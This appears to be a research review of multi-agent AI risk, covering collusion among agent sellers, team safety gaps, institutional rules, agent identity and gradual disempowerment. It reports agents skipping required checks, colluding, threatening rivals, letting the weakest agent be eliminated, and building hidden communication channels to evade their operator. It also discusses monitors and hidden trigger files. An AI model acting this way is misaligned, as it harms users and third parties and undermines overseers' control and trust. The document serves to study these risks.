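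The extra requests are not always a problem. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on how many people have claimed benefits in the past, which can be fewer than the number entitled to them. If AI helped the rest to claim, the department would face a shortfall, but people would be getting benefits they were already legally entitled to.

Governments' responses may be more dangerous than the problem they are meant to solve. Governments had responded in 56% of the cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made access harder in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Fees and compulsory appointments work quickly, but they deter poor and vulnerable people most. A government that only wanted to clear a backlog could cut off citizens' influence this way.

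AI could instead help officials read public comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) discusses a US air-quality rule that attracted 700,000 comments. It suggests that AI could group such comments by issue, and that agencies could count duplicates as a sign of public concern without treating each as separate evidence. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a biased filter would silence some people and amplify others. Agencies could reduce that risk by disclosing how they weight comments, as the article also proposes.

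### Does slow adoption protect people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects depended on how people and organisations chose to use them. They argue that AI's abilities may improve quickly, but organisations need far longer to rebuild their work around it, and people can keep control by doing more to supervise it. If so, society would have time to notice and correct problems.

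Public offices seem to be adopting AI slowly. In the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, most of the governments' AI tools handled only one step of a process. But the public had adopted AI faster than the offices had, which contributed to the overload. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions shape AI's effects, but adds that institutions also change in response to AI, which can create new risks.

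Slow adoption alone also doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since they describe a gradual process. It would delay the loss of influence, but people would still have to use the extra time. The critical essay argues that they would, because the danger would become clearer as it grew and AI could help with the response. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, writing that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan and that a country which gave up AI's economic benefits to protect its people's influence could fall behind countries that did not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites gradual disempowerment as one reason to design new institutions for AI agents.

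The strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore the prediction that people will stay in charge of AI's work. People can stay in charge only if supervisors understand what they approve and can refuse it without losing their jobs or customers.

### Signs that people are losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's and AI's shares of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. They would also track how much AI spends without supervision, how much popular content it creates, and how large a role it plays in courts, policing and lawmaking.

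No single indicator would settle the question. A fall in labour's share of income shows that income is moving from workers to owners, but the owners are still people. AI could write most of a country's laws while carrying out its voters' wishes better than before. The evidence would be more convincing if labour's share fell and governments then paid less attention to what most citizens want. Researchers could look for this by repeating Gilens and Page's comparison of public opinion and policy.

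Another useful test is whether people can take back decisions they have handed to AI. If a company or ministry could not return some of its work to human staff without ruinous losses, its formal power over its AI would mean little. It could discover this early by running drills in which human staff temporarily take over the work.

Few such measurements exist. Kulveit and colleagues give historical figures for wages and consumer spending as a baseline, and in August 2025 Duvenaud described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much influence people are losing. The 84 cases of strained services mostly show ordinary people asking more of their governments, which is the opposite of disempowerment. They would become a warning sign if governments responded by permanently closing the channels people use to be heard.

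## How far can technical methods reach?

A purely technical measure, which leaves everyone's rules and rewards as they are, may fall short for five reasons. Research could address only some of them.

| Why the measure may fall short | Could research alone fix this? |
|---|---|
| Tests of single models miss how groups behave | Mostly, if one operator runs the group |
| Whoever pays for a safeguard may not receive its benefit | Only by making the safeguard cheap enough |
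| Rivals can decline to adopt it | Only if the harm stops without them |
| People disagree about what the system should do | No, but they agree on avoiding many harms |
| Nobody controls or answers for the whole | No, but research can help show who contributed |

### Teams that lose what their members had

Developers mostly test models one at a time. In August 2026, Anderson listed only two exceptions in developers' safety reports for new models. These were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of group ability in Anthropic's report on Opus 5.

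A single agent's results are a poor guide to how a team will behave. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave five Claude models the two software tasks that Shen and colleagues had used. Each model worked once as a single agent and once as a team of eight programmers and a project manager. In the hospital task, the safety score was the percentage of sepsis patients that the finished program selected for treatment. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored 59 percentage points lower than a single Mythos Preview agent, but teams of the less capable Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 point lower than a single Sonnet 4.6 agent. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between single agent and team, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

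Newer models did not reliably do better. Shen and colleagues found that the hospital gap almost disappeared with Opus 4.5, but Srinivasan and colleagues measured gaps of about 35 points with the later Opus 4.6 and 4.7, in teams organised somewhat differently.

The main cause in the hospital task seems to have been that no agent took responsibility for the finished program. Agents in teams were less likely to run it on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results less well.

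Reviewers again failed to close the gap reliably, even when told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Teams did much better when the project manager wrote down what the whole system had to achieve for safety and one programmer became safety lead, with authority to change any file. This combination brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in the hospital task, but they still scored 8 points lower in the news task with Opus 4.6.

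All five models came from Anthropic, so other developers' models may need different remedies. But research can close this gap when one operator runs the team, because that operator can appoint a safety lead without anyone else's consent. The ten restaurant-booking agents have ten operators and no project manager, so no one can appoint a safety lead for the whole group without the others' consent.

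### Who pays, and who can refuse

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on other people. It has *social alignment* if it also takes account of everyone it affects. In one example, the operator of a social network builds a system to keep users engaged, learns that the system is making politics more polarised, and leaves it running. The system is directly aligned because it does what the operator wants. The operator would lose some engagement by fixing the problem, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

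Discoveries about training do not change who receives that benefit, but research can make a safeguard less burdensome. In the race between AI developers, this worked when every precaution took half as long, but not when teams gained a little safety without effort and could trade it for speed.

An experiment in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows both how much training can achieve and why operators might refuse it. Two agents completed tasks and checked each other's work over ten rounds. They were supposed to approve work only after reading the other agent's full log, but their messages were too short to contain it, so following the rule meant rejecting everything. After each round, the agents were told whether their verdicts matched the work's quality. About 87% of the work was correct, so an agent that followed the rule was usually told it had been wrong. Untrained agents soon found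 reasons to abandon the rule, and in 65% of rounds both approved work without the required evidence.

Luo and colleagues then trained the agents by rewarding verdicts based on evidence. Joint approvals without evidence fell to 1% of rounds, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before.

Simply penalising the approval of bad work would have been less reliable. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, with an extra penalty λ for approving work that turns out to be bad. If the work is correct with probability p, approving it unchecked remains the better choice unless λ is at least

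(4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The penalty needed to make the agents check each other grows as they become more reliable, from about 11 when p is 0.87 to 196 when p is 0.99.

When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent approved work without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. Its partner hardly changed. It approved work without the log in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained. The trained agent also gave up points. A correct verdict earned 10 points, so without the log, approving earned 8.7 on average and rejecting earned 1.3. If operators were paid in these points, they would have a reason to go back to the untrained agent.

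How much harm one agent can prevent by refusing depends on how many participants the harm requires. Joint approval requires both agents, so having a single trained agent cut it from 65% of rounds to 8.5%. In the restaurant example, every extra request adds to the harm, so one agent that holds back prevents only a tenth of it. In the race between developers, a careful team achieves little if a careless one wins.

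### Whose goals?

An agent may have to answer to its developer, the company that deploys it and the person using it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that deciding whose interests come first when they conflict is partly a choice about values.

Voting doesn't always settle such a choice. Suppose three diners have to choose how booking agents should share out tables.

| Diner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
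|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | First come, first served | Lottery | Auction |
| Ben | Lottery | Auction | First come, first served |
| Cleo | Auction | First come, first served | Lottery |

Two of the three prefer first come, first served to a lottery, two prefer a lottery to an auction, and two prefer an auction to first come, first served, so whichever rule an agent follows, a majority would prefer a different one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can always avoid this problem while meeting a few basic conditions, unless one person decides everything.

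This is a limit in principle, but it matters less for structural risk than it may seem. Korinek and Balwit argue that a system can still respect the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. The ten diners might never agree about lotteries and auctions, but they would all rather end at 0 than at −5. Disagreement about values didn't cause the shortage of tables, though it can stop people from choosing a remedy.

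A further difficulty, Großmann argues, is that AI can change the values it is supposed to follow. If people who talk to agents every day become more willing to let them decide, an agent that later makes more decisions will seem better aligned. One answer is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann considers this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but says people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

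### When nobody is in charge of the whole

Liability law depends on identifying who acted, what they did and what harm it caused. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* argues that this approach fails when harm comes from thousands of interactions. It also compares the EU AI Act's focus on evaluating individual models to regulators' focus on individual banks before the financial crisis. Its main example is the Hugging Face breach, in which around 1,200 agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages. But OpenAI ran those agents and could have stopped them, so the breach is a weak example of harm without a responsible party.

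*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, addresses the harder case of agents that belong to different organisations. Part of the difficulty is technical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* calls for methods that detect unsafe behaviour among many agents and trace it to its source, even when the agents serve different parties and nobody can see everything they do. Such methods could show that ten companies' agents had each contributed a tenth of some damage, but not whether each company should pay a tenth, and they would not give anyone the right to switch off another company's agent.

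### Does alignment have to start again at every level?

Großmann argues that if aligning a model is supposed to make it safe to deploy, its alignment has to hold when it interacts with other aligned models. If the group has to be aligned separately, aligning each model was not enough to make it safe to deploy. The same problem arises when the group interacts with people and institutions, and when incentives change. Großmann concludes that alignment "has to be re-established at each level of organization".

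The evidence supports the weaker claim that alignment often fails to carry over from single agents to groups. Großmann accepts that none of the cited experiments started with agents known to be perfectly aligned. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, agents that accept correction when acting alone also accept it when acting together, if the profits from their projects simply add up. Starting again is also possible in some cases, since Srinivasan and colleagues largely managed it for teams.

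Who can carry out alignment depends on the level. A developer can align a model, and an operator can align a team of agents. No one can do the same for competing companies or states unless an institution creates that role.

Großmann also cites impossibility results about alignment, which resemble Franco and Gershenson's proof that no general method can test whether an agent is safe. Similar limits apply to monitors that judge each action before an agent takes it.

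These results have little to do with how structural risks arise, because they would hold even if only one agent existed. The ten booking agents would leave their users at −5 even if someone had proved that each agent always did what its user wanted.

The impossibility results matter more for remedies, because they would apply to an inspector who had to certify a rival's AI as safe in every possible situation. An agreement can avoid this problem by covering something easier to check. For example, Luo and colleagues used a simple text comparison to check whether an agent had received the full log. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no general method can verify an arbitrary agent after someone has tampered with it, but that audits of a limited number of steps are feasible. Such an audit could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a system passes a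 test without revealing anything else about it. That might help with companies that keep inspectors out to protect trade secrets.

Großmann argues that approximate alignment is not good enough because rare failures add up. A system that failed once per million uses would still fail 1,000 times a day if people used it a billion times daily. This is a good reason to limit the damage each failure can do, but the failures are a structural problem only if incentives or interactions between agents make them spread.

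### Safety settings that conflict

Even an operator that controls all its agents has to choose between risks. Anthropic tested two situations that call for opposite attitudes to trust.

In one test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could have noticed the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

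In the other, groups of four agents chose between two options, for example when hiring someone or buying a property. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and each fact that should have changed their minds was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The groups tended to rely on what everyone already knew, and agents either kept their own information to themselves or didn't press it.

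Making agents more sceptical would protect them from liars but could also make them ignore a lone colleague who is right. Suppose half of all lone dissenters are lying and half are right. An agent that always believes them will be wrong half the time, and so will one that never does. To do better, an agent must be able to tell which dissenters are lying. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so this ability can improve with the model. Anthropic points out that people also rely on reputations, courts and peer review, which penalize lying but don't make anyone better at judging what is true.

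Training creates similar conflicts, several of which Anderson describes.

| What training rewards | Intended benefit | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Working for a team | Agents can share large tasks | Agents follow a group that is breaking the rules |
| Each agent's own contribution | Agents have less reason to leave the work to others | Agents exaggerate their work or hide it from colleagues |
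| Resisting exploitation | Agents are harder to cheat | Agents threaten rivals, form cartels or resist correction |

The evidence for these side effects varies. Claude made threats and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena after training against exploitation. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator contributed to the Hugging Face breach. The effects of rewarding individual contributions are mostly predictions.

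Developers have strong reasons to train agents together anyway. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, and in September 2026 it announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Strangers' agents might be able to trick such cooperative models into working against their own users, a possibility raised in the article. Training agents never to coordinate with outsiders would reduce this risk and make price-fixing harder, but it would also prevent them from agreeing on a truce.

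Cutting off communication also has a drawback. In Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents, the same channels carried both the cheating method and complaints about it. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, the researchers argue that agents without a legitimate channel will build hidden ones, and recommend channels that agents want to use and people can monitor. The agents in the Hugging Face breach built their own channels after OpenAI gave them no permitted way to communicate.

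An operator can choose different settings for different jobs. For example, it can let its programmers' agents talk freely while forbidding its pricing agents to discuss prices with competitors. But an operator acting in its own interest may prefer settings that make its agents cooperative with each other and ruthless towards everyone else.

### The case for technical work

Technical methods could still prevent much of the harm seen so far. The Hugging Face breach and the cheating at Google DeepMind each involved one company's agents, and that company could change the agents' training, tools and supervision. Operators can also test a group of agents before using it, for example with Nakamura and colleagues' measures of collusion.

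A developer with many customers can also influence agents it doesn't operate. If it trains its booking agents to give enough weight to other diners, an operator still gains 4 by switching to a selfish competitor. But if the competitor's model is worse in other ways by more than 4, the operator will stay. The developer can therefore protect outsiders as long as its product keeps that lead. Korinek and Balwit warn that relying on such generosity is risky, because someone who acts for society but misjudges what people want becomes, in effect, a dictator. A developer that sets these weights alone should therefore expect others to demand a say.

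The strongest argument for technical work is that agreements are hard to enforce without it. Suppose a company would gain $4 million by secretly breaking an agreement. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed $40 million to make cheating unprofitable. If they catch eight in ten, a fine just above $5 million is enough. Better detection can make a rule work when a larger fine would be politically impossible or more than the company could pay.

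However, detecting violations doesn't replace fining them. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) similarly points out that agents can know the facts, confirm every collaborator's identity and still knowingly do something forbidden.

### What "purely" rules out

A purely technical measure fails when too few of the people who need to adopt it have a reason to. This can happen even when one adopter would be enough. In the example of the two petrol stations, either owner could end the high prices but would lose money by doing so. Better software would not change that, even with proof that it worked.

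Technical measures may still be enough when they pay for themselves, or when one operator controls every agent involved and bears enough of the harm to want to prevent it. In other cases, someone has to change the rewards, which usually requires technical tools. For example, the restaurant-booking service could charge 9 for each extra request only if it could tell whose agent had sent it.

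## Which rules and infrastructure for agents have been tried?

Most rules written specifically for AI agents exist only in simulations and proposals. Suppose the restaurant-booking service adopted such a rule, banning extra requests instead of charging for them and fining operators who break the ban. Breaking it would still be worth 4 to an operator.

| Part of the rule | Effect on the operator's choice |
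|---|---|
| Identity | The fine reaches the right operator. One that can escape by opening a new account at a cost of 1 will never lose more than 1. |
| Records | The service can prove which agent made the request. |
| Detection | If the service catches half of the extra requests, the fine has to exceed 8. |
| Sanction | A large enough fine turns the gain into a loss. |
| Appeal | If the service also fines a tenth of obedient operators by mistake, the fine has to exceed 10, because obeying no longer guarantees safety. Correcting the mistakes brings the figure back to 8. |
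| Repair | Cancelling the extra booking gives the table back to other diners. |

### Fines for colluding sellers

Researchers in Rome published two papers called *Institutional AI* in 2026. One proposes a system of enforced rules for agents, and the other tests it on agents acting as sellers. The researchers use a distinction between norms and rules from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A norm specifies who must do what and when, and a rule adds a penalty for not complying. Training and written instructions give an agent only norms, which it may break when that helps it reach its goal.

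The rules are in a public, machine-readable file that lists each standing a seller can have (active, warned, fined or suspended), the permitted moves between standings and the evidence that triggers each move. One program, the Oracle, compares the market's public records with fixed thresholds. Another, the Controller, carries out only the moves in the file and logs each one. Neither program needs access to the agents' internals, so the same rules can apply to any model. Sellers can also recover their standing. A warning expires, and two rounds of improved behaviour earn a credit that reduces a fine.

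The fines rise from 35% of a seller's profit in that round to 75% and then 100%. If collusion raised a seller's profit from $1,000 to $1,200, a 35% fine would take $420, so collusion would stop being profitable only if the seller were fined in at least 48% of rounds. With a 100% fine, one round in six would be enough.

In the test, two language-model sellers chose how much of each of two products to make. They could collude by each leaving one product mostly to the other seller. The researchers tested six pairings of three models, with a total of 90 runs under each set of rules.

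| Result | No rules | Written ban on collusion | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Sellers' average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two GPT-5 Mini sellers colluded more with it than without it. But the threat of a penalty was rarely enough by itself. At least one warning or penalty was needed in 81 of the 90 runs, and the Controller imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

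*Institutional AI* measures success largely by the same signs of market division that its Oracle looked for. A seller that learned to stay just below the Oracle's thresholds would look more competitive, whether or not customers paid less. The sellers also received notices every round explaining their standing and how to improve it, so the fines may not account for the whole effect.

### The same agents under different rules

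A rule can also make agents more dangerous. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) kept the agents and their task the same and changed only the sentence specifying who would bear the loss if they failed. Three agents held unequal shares of 12 units and together had to contribute enough to reach a target. If they fell short, a rule determined which of them would be eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

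| Whom the rule eliminates after a failure | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, but only after the final round | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| One agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| One agent chosen by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, so an operator would have to test a rule again after switching models.

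The rule against the poorest agent gave the richer agents a way to eliminate it. In one game, three agents had 1, 5 and 6 units and together needed to contribute 10. The two richer agents could reach that total by themselves, or contribute nothing and let the rule eliminate the third. GPT-5.1 agents eliminated the poorest agent in 81% of single-round games when the rule specified who would bear the loss, and in 22% when it didn't, although the payoffs were identical. In longer games, hiding who would bear the loss gave only brief protection, because the agents worked out the rule from who was eliminated.

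These games are far simpler than a real deployment, and few operators would write a rule that eliminates the weakest participant. But a company might well shut down the agent with the smallest budget after a team misses its target, which would give the other agents a similar reason to let that agent fail.

### Agents that share a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether agents can manage a shared resource without imposed rules. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the remaining 40 tonnes grow back to only 80, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 tonnes each.

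Most of the 15 models never kept the lake, or an equivalent pasture or river, going for 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Adding one greedy newcomer cut GPT-4o's success rate to 33.3%.

Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took too much. However, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that the prompt also included the largest safe catch. This left the agents less to calculate, so the improvement is only weak evidence that they became more considerate.

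In a newer version, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents wrote their own laws as short programs, which software tested on a copy of the game. If a majority approved a law, the game enforced it. Every agent needed 7 units of fish per round to survive. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

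A group could still avoid starvation by expelling a member early. Agents often proposed this, but passed only 1.6% of the proposals in which a preview named the member who would be expelled. Rehm then had agents vote repeatedly on versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named someone who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later. People who let agents write binding rules would need to check for harm that a preview doesn't show.

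Starting with 100 units in a common fund raised the share of runs without starvation to 27.5% (11 of 40). Ten of those 11 groups kept all five members. Letting the agents reason at length also produced 11 runs without starvation, but every one of those groups expelled someone. The two interventions have the same number of successes only because Rehm counts expulsion separately from starvation.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calculates whether agents could have sustained the resource at all. Without this check, researchers might blame a shortage on a failure to cooperate when no amount of restraint could have prevented it.

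Designers also can't count on agents to punish each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares simulations with an experiment on people. When participants could pay to punish one another, people contributed about 12 tokens more to a common fund in the final round, while language-model agents contributed up to 2.3 tokens less. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which older models contributed 69–94% of what they could, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed only 27–63%. The outputs of o1 and o3 included explicit arguments for letting others contribute. Punishing a cheat creates another collective-action problem because the whole group benefits but only the punisher bears the cost. The Controller in the seller experiment avoided this problem because neither seller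 had to pay to punish the other.

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the fishing problem to software. Agents already share computing power, public databases and open-source code, which the researchers call artificial commons. They want evaluators to test a model together with the rules it will work under. They say penalties must be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, so they don't simply recommend more punishment. The experiments so far give much better evidence about whether penalties change behaviour than about whether they are fair.

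### Markets built for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, propose designing whole markets for agents in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They want a controlled boundary between these markets and the human economy, so that a crash among agents would not immediately spread. Agents might use their own currency. For instance, if two people wanted the same holiday flat, one person's agent could give way in return for a payment, which that person could spend on something they cared about more.

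People would first have to agree on how much currency each agent received. Even equal budgets might not produce equal results, because more capable assistants negotiate better deals. The boundary is also hard to create because it depends on what everyone's agents do, so Tomašev and colleagues regard building one as itself a collective-action problem.

A second paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), combines market rules with safety standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation. It starts from the possibility that many limited agents could together become as capable as a general-purpose AI.

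One of their market rules resembles the booking charge. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because the extra text would make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. Another rule requires agents to pay a deposit before high-stakes work, which they forfeit if they act maliciously or negligently. This would deal with operators who open a new account to avoid a fine, because the market would already hold their money.

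Tomašev and colleagues also propose circuit breakers that slow or stop trading when activity surges. Kohli's simulation of automated wealth management offers some support, since a similar cap reduced extreme losses. Much of the rest of the proposal is untested, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Deposits and fines both require someone to know who is behind an agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) separate this into three tasks in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. *Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company. *Certification* verifies facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of the agent and points to the other information. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private until a court or an injured party needed it.

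Websites can already require logins, but a login often identifies only an account, and one user may run several agents through it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) therefore proposes an identifier for each running copy of an AI system. It notes that the reports developers publish about a model can't identify individual copies, because they describe the system as a whole.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) sets out a formal way to build such identities from *decentralised identifiers*, unique codes that cryptography can generate without a central provider. Some of these codes cost almost nothing to create and require no registration, which suits an agent that exists for one small task. But a code alone does not make an operator accountable, because the operator could discard it after a fine and create another unless it were tied to a verified owner or a deposit.

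| Function | Already in use | Still mainly a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account logins and banks' identity checks | An ID for every running agent, linked to a responsible owner |
| Communication | Standards such as A2A and MCP, which connect agents to each other and to tools | Reliable ways for agents to make binding commitments |
| Records | Logs that each company keeps | Tamper-proof records that trace an action across companies |
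| Sanctions | Account suspensions by individual platforms | Deposits and penalties that apply throughout an agent market |

Adoption will be uneven because agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a company can benefit from a way to undo its own agent's mistakes even if nobody else has one. Chan and colleagues suggest that groups with few resources might start with tools that are useful without wide adoption.

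### One booking assistant, three kinds of control

In August 2026, the Australian government published a framework for deciding who can apply which controls. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote the framework, which does not commit the government to any policy. They distinguish between situations where a single organisation governs all the agents, where several organisations follow shared rules, and where agents meet in the open with no common authority.

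In each situation, the framework asks four things:

- who caused an outcome (attribution)
- who allowed the agent to act (authorisation)
- whether people can follow events and intervene (oversight)
- whether the agents work properly together (evaluation).

In one of its examples, a contractor asks a company's travel chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request in ordinary prose to the company's booking agent, which treats the traveller as an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. The company controls both agents, so it can fix this on its own by making the chatbot fill in a form with fields for the airport and class of travel. If a field is empty, the booking agent stops and requests the missing information.

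The same deployment becomes harder to govern if the company hires a travel agency whose own agent makes the bookings and earns a commission. The form would prevent misunderstandings, but the agency's agent could fill in every field correctly and still choose an expensive hotel. The company can't retrain that agent, but it could use the contract to limit the price the agent may authorise and require shared logs that show who chose the hotel. The two companies could also test their agents together before using them, and agree on who can stop a booking and who pays for a mistake.

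If the chatbot instead deals with unknown hotel agents on the open web, there may be no contract. The company can limit what the chatbot spends, check the hotel's identity where possible, or refuse to deal with the hotel. It can't by itself create a public system of identifiers or a court for disputes between agents.

A company may enter this third situation without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers changes once those customers send their own agents. In mid-2026 the organisations they consulted rarely connected several agents on purpose, and most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. The framework therefore prepares companies for problems that most have not yet had to manage.

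### Who would enforce the rules?

Agents can evade a fixed threshold by staying just below it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. *Institutional AI* instead publishes its rules, so that agents can respond to them and outsiders can check how the enforcer applies them. Secrecy makes the rules harder to game but also makes unfair penalties harder to challenge. An enforcer could publish a list of prohibited conduct and penalties, keep the triggers secret, and show its evidence to anyone it fines.

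An enforcer can also abuse its power. A company or group of agents that gained control of a market's identity system could exclude its rivals or switch off the safeguards. Simulations have rarely tested this risk, because experimenters usually supply an honest enforcer or give all agents equal powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) begins to test it with a simulation in which one agent can take everything left in a shared pool.

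The collusion test is also small, with only two sellers and no private messages, contracts or new competitors. In a larger market, the enforcer would have to distinguish collusion from similar responses to the same costs, and sellers could move to another market.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for systematic comparisons of rules and argues that legitimate human authority must decide what the agents are for and which risks are acceptable. Truong and colleagues take a similar view, even for a future in which AI can design and run institutions itself. Neither principle gives the people in charge a reason to enforce a rule that costs them money.

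The restaurant-booking service can act because it controls the bookings, and it has a motive to act because restaurants may leave if its users' agents keep tables empty. An online marketplace has the same power over its sellers, but its motives are mixed. Fining colluding sellers could attract customers through lower prices, or drive the sellers to a marketplace that doesn't fine them. Safety checks can also put an agent at a disadvantage, because they make it slower and more expensive than its competitors. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge higher prices, but this works only if buyers value the protection. A law that bound every marketplace would at least prevent sellers from escaping fines by switching marketplaces.

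## Which research programmes work on these risks?

Much of the evidence on structural risk comes from people who mainly work on something else, such as economists who study petrol prices or engineers who test new models. Only a few programmes concentrate on interacting agents or on institutions that stop serving people. These programmes have described in detail how harm could arise, but they have much less evidence of how often it does or which remedies work outside a simulation.

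### How do agents behave together?

The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million philanthropic commitment. It funds research on cooperation between AI systems, trains early-career researchers and does some of its own research. Its best-known output is Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks, which Google DeepMind staff helped write.

In August 2026 Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, set out two concerns about large groups of agents. One is that many could turn harmful at the same time. Companies often argue that a model is safe because it shows no sign of a hidden goal that it pursues in every situation. But such a model could still misbehave whenever it reads a particular file. If thousands of copies work on one company's code, they might all read that file on the same day. Anderson therefore wants the models that monitor agents to come from a different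 model family, because they are less likely to react to the file in the same way.

The other concern is that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck and look for help than one with a modest goal. If a company keeps shutting such groups down, the most persistent ones will survive. The Hugging Face breach supports parts of this argument, because the agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck, and they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had cleared it. But their goal never grew beyond getting the answers to a test.

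The foundation's work deals mainly with agents and much less with the rivalry between the companies that build them.

Researchers at Google DeepMind treat the subject as a market design problem. The two papers by Tomašev and colleagues propose currencies, deposits and circuit breakers for agents, most of which are still untested. The company's main safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, leaves out structural risks.

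Anthropic studies these risks through experiments. Its main publication on them, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, covers price-fixing, group decisions and contests over a shared program. The agents are mostly copies of Anthropic's own models, so the results are weak evidence of how agents from rival developers would treat each other.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* comes from a Berlin institute of Fraunhofer, a German organisation for applied research. Paul Darius, Thomas Hoppe and Andrei Aleksandrov reviewed existing studies and constructed two scenarios of their own. In one, AI agents help run an electricity grid and trade power. The three researchers describe four patterns that could emerge there:

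- trading agents follow one another and make prices swing
- sellers collude without an agreement
- different types of agent make the market chaotic
- agents develop their own ways of communicating.

In the other scenario, agents that work in social welfare develop shared norms, which turn into an implicit system for scoring people.

The researchers also created a graphical notation called Agentology. Its two types of diagram show the agents in a system and the patterns of behaviour that arise among them. An engineer could use the diagrams to look for feedback loops before connecting the agents. Finally, the researchers compiled a taxonomy of the risks from the literature and the scenarios. It generalises many of the risks that Hammond and colleagues describe and adds others, such as those that arise when agents leave a system.

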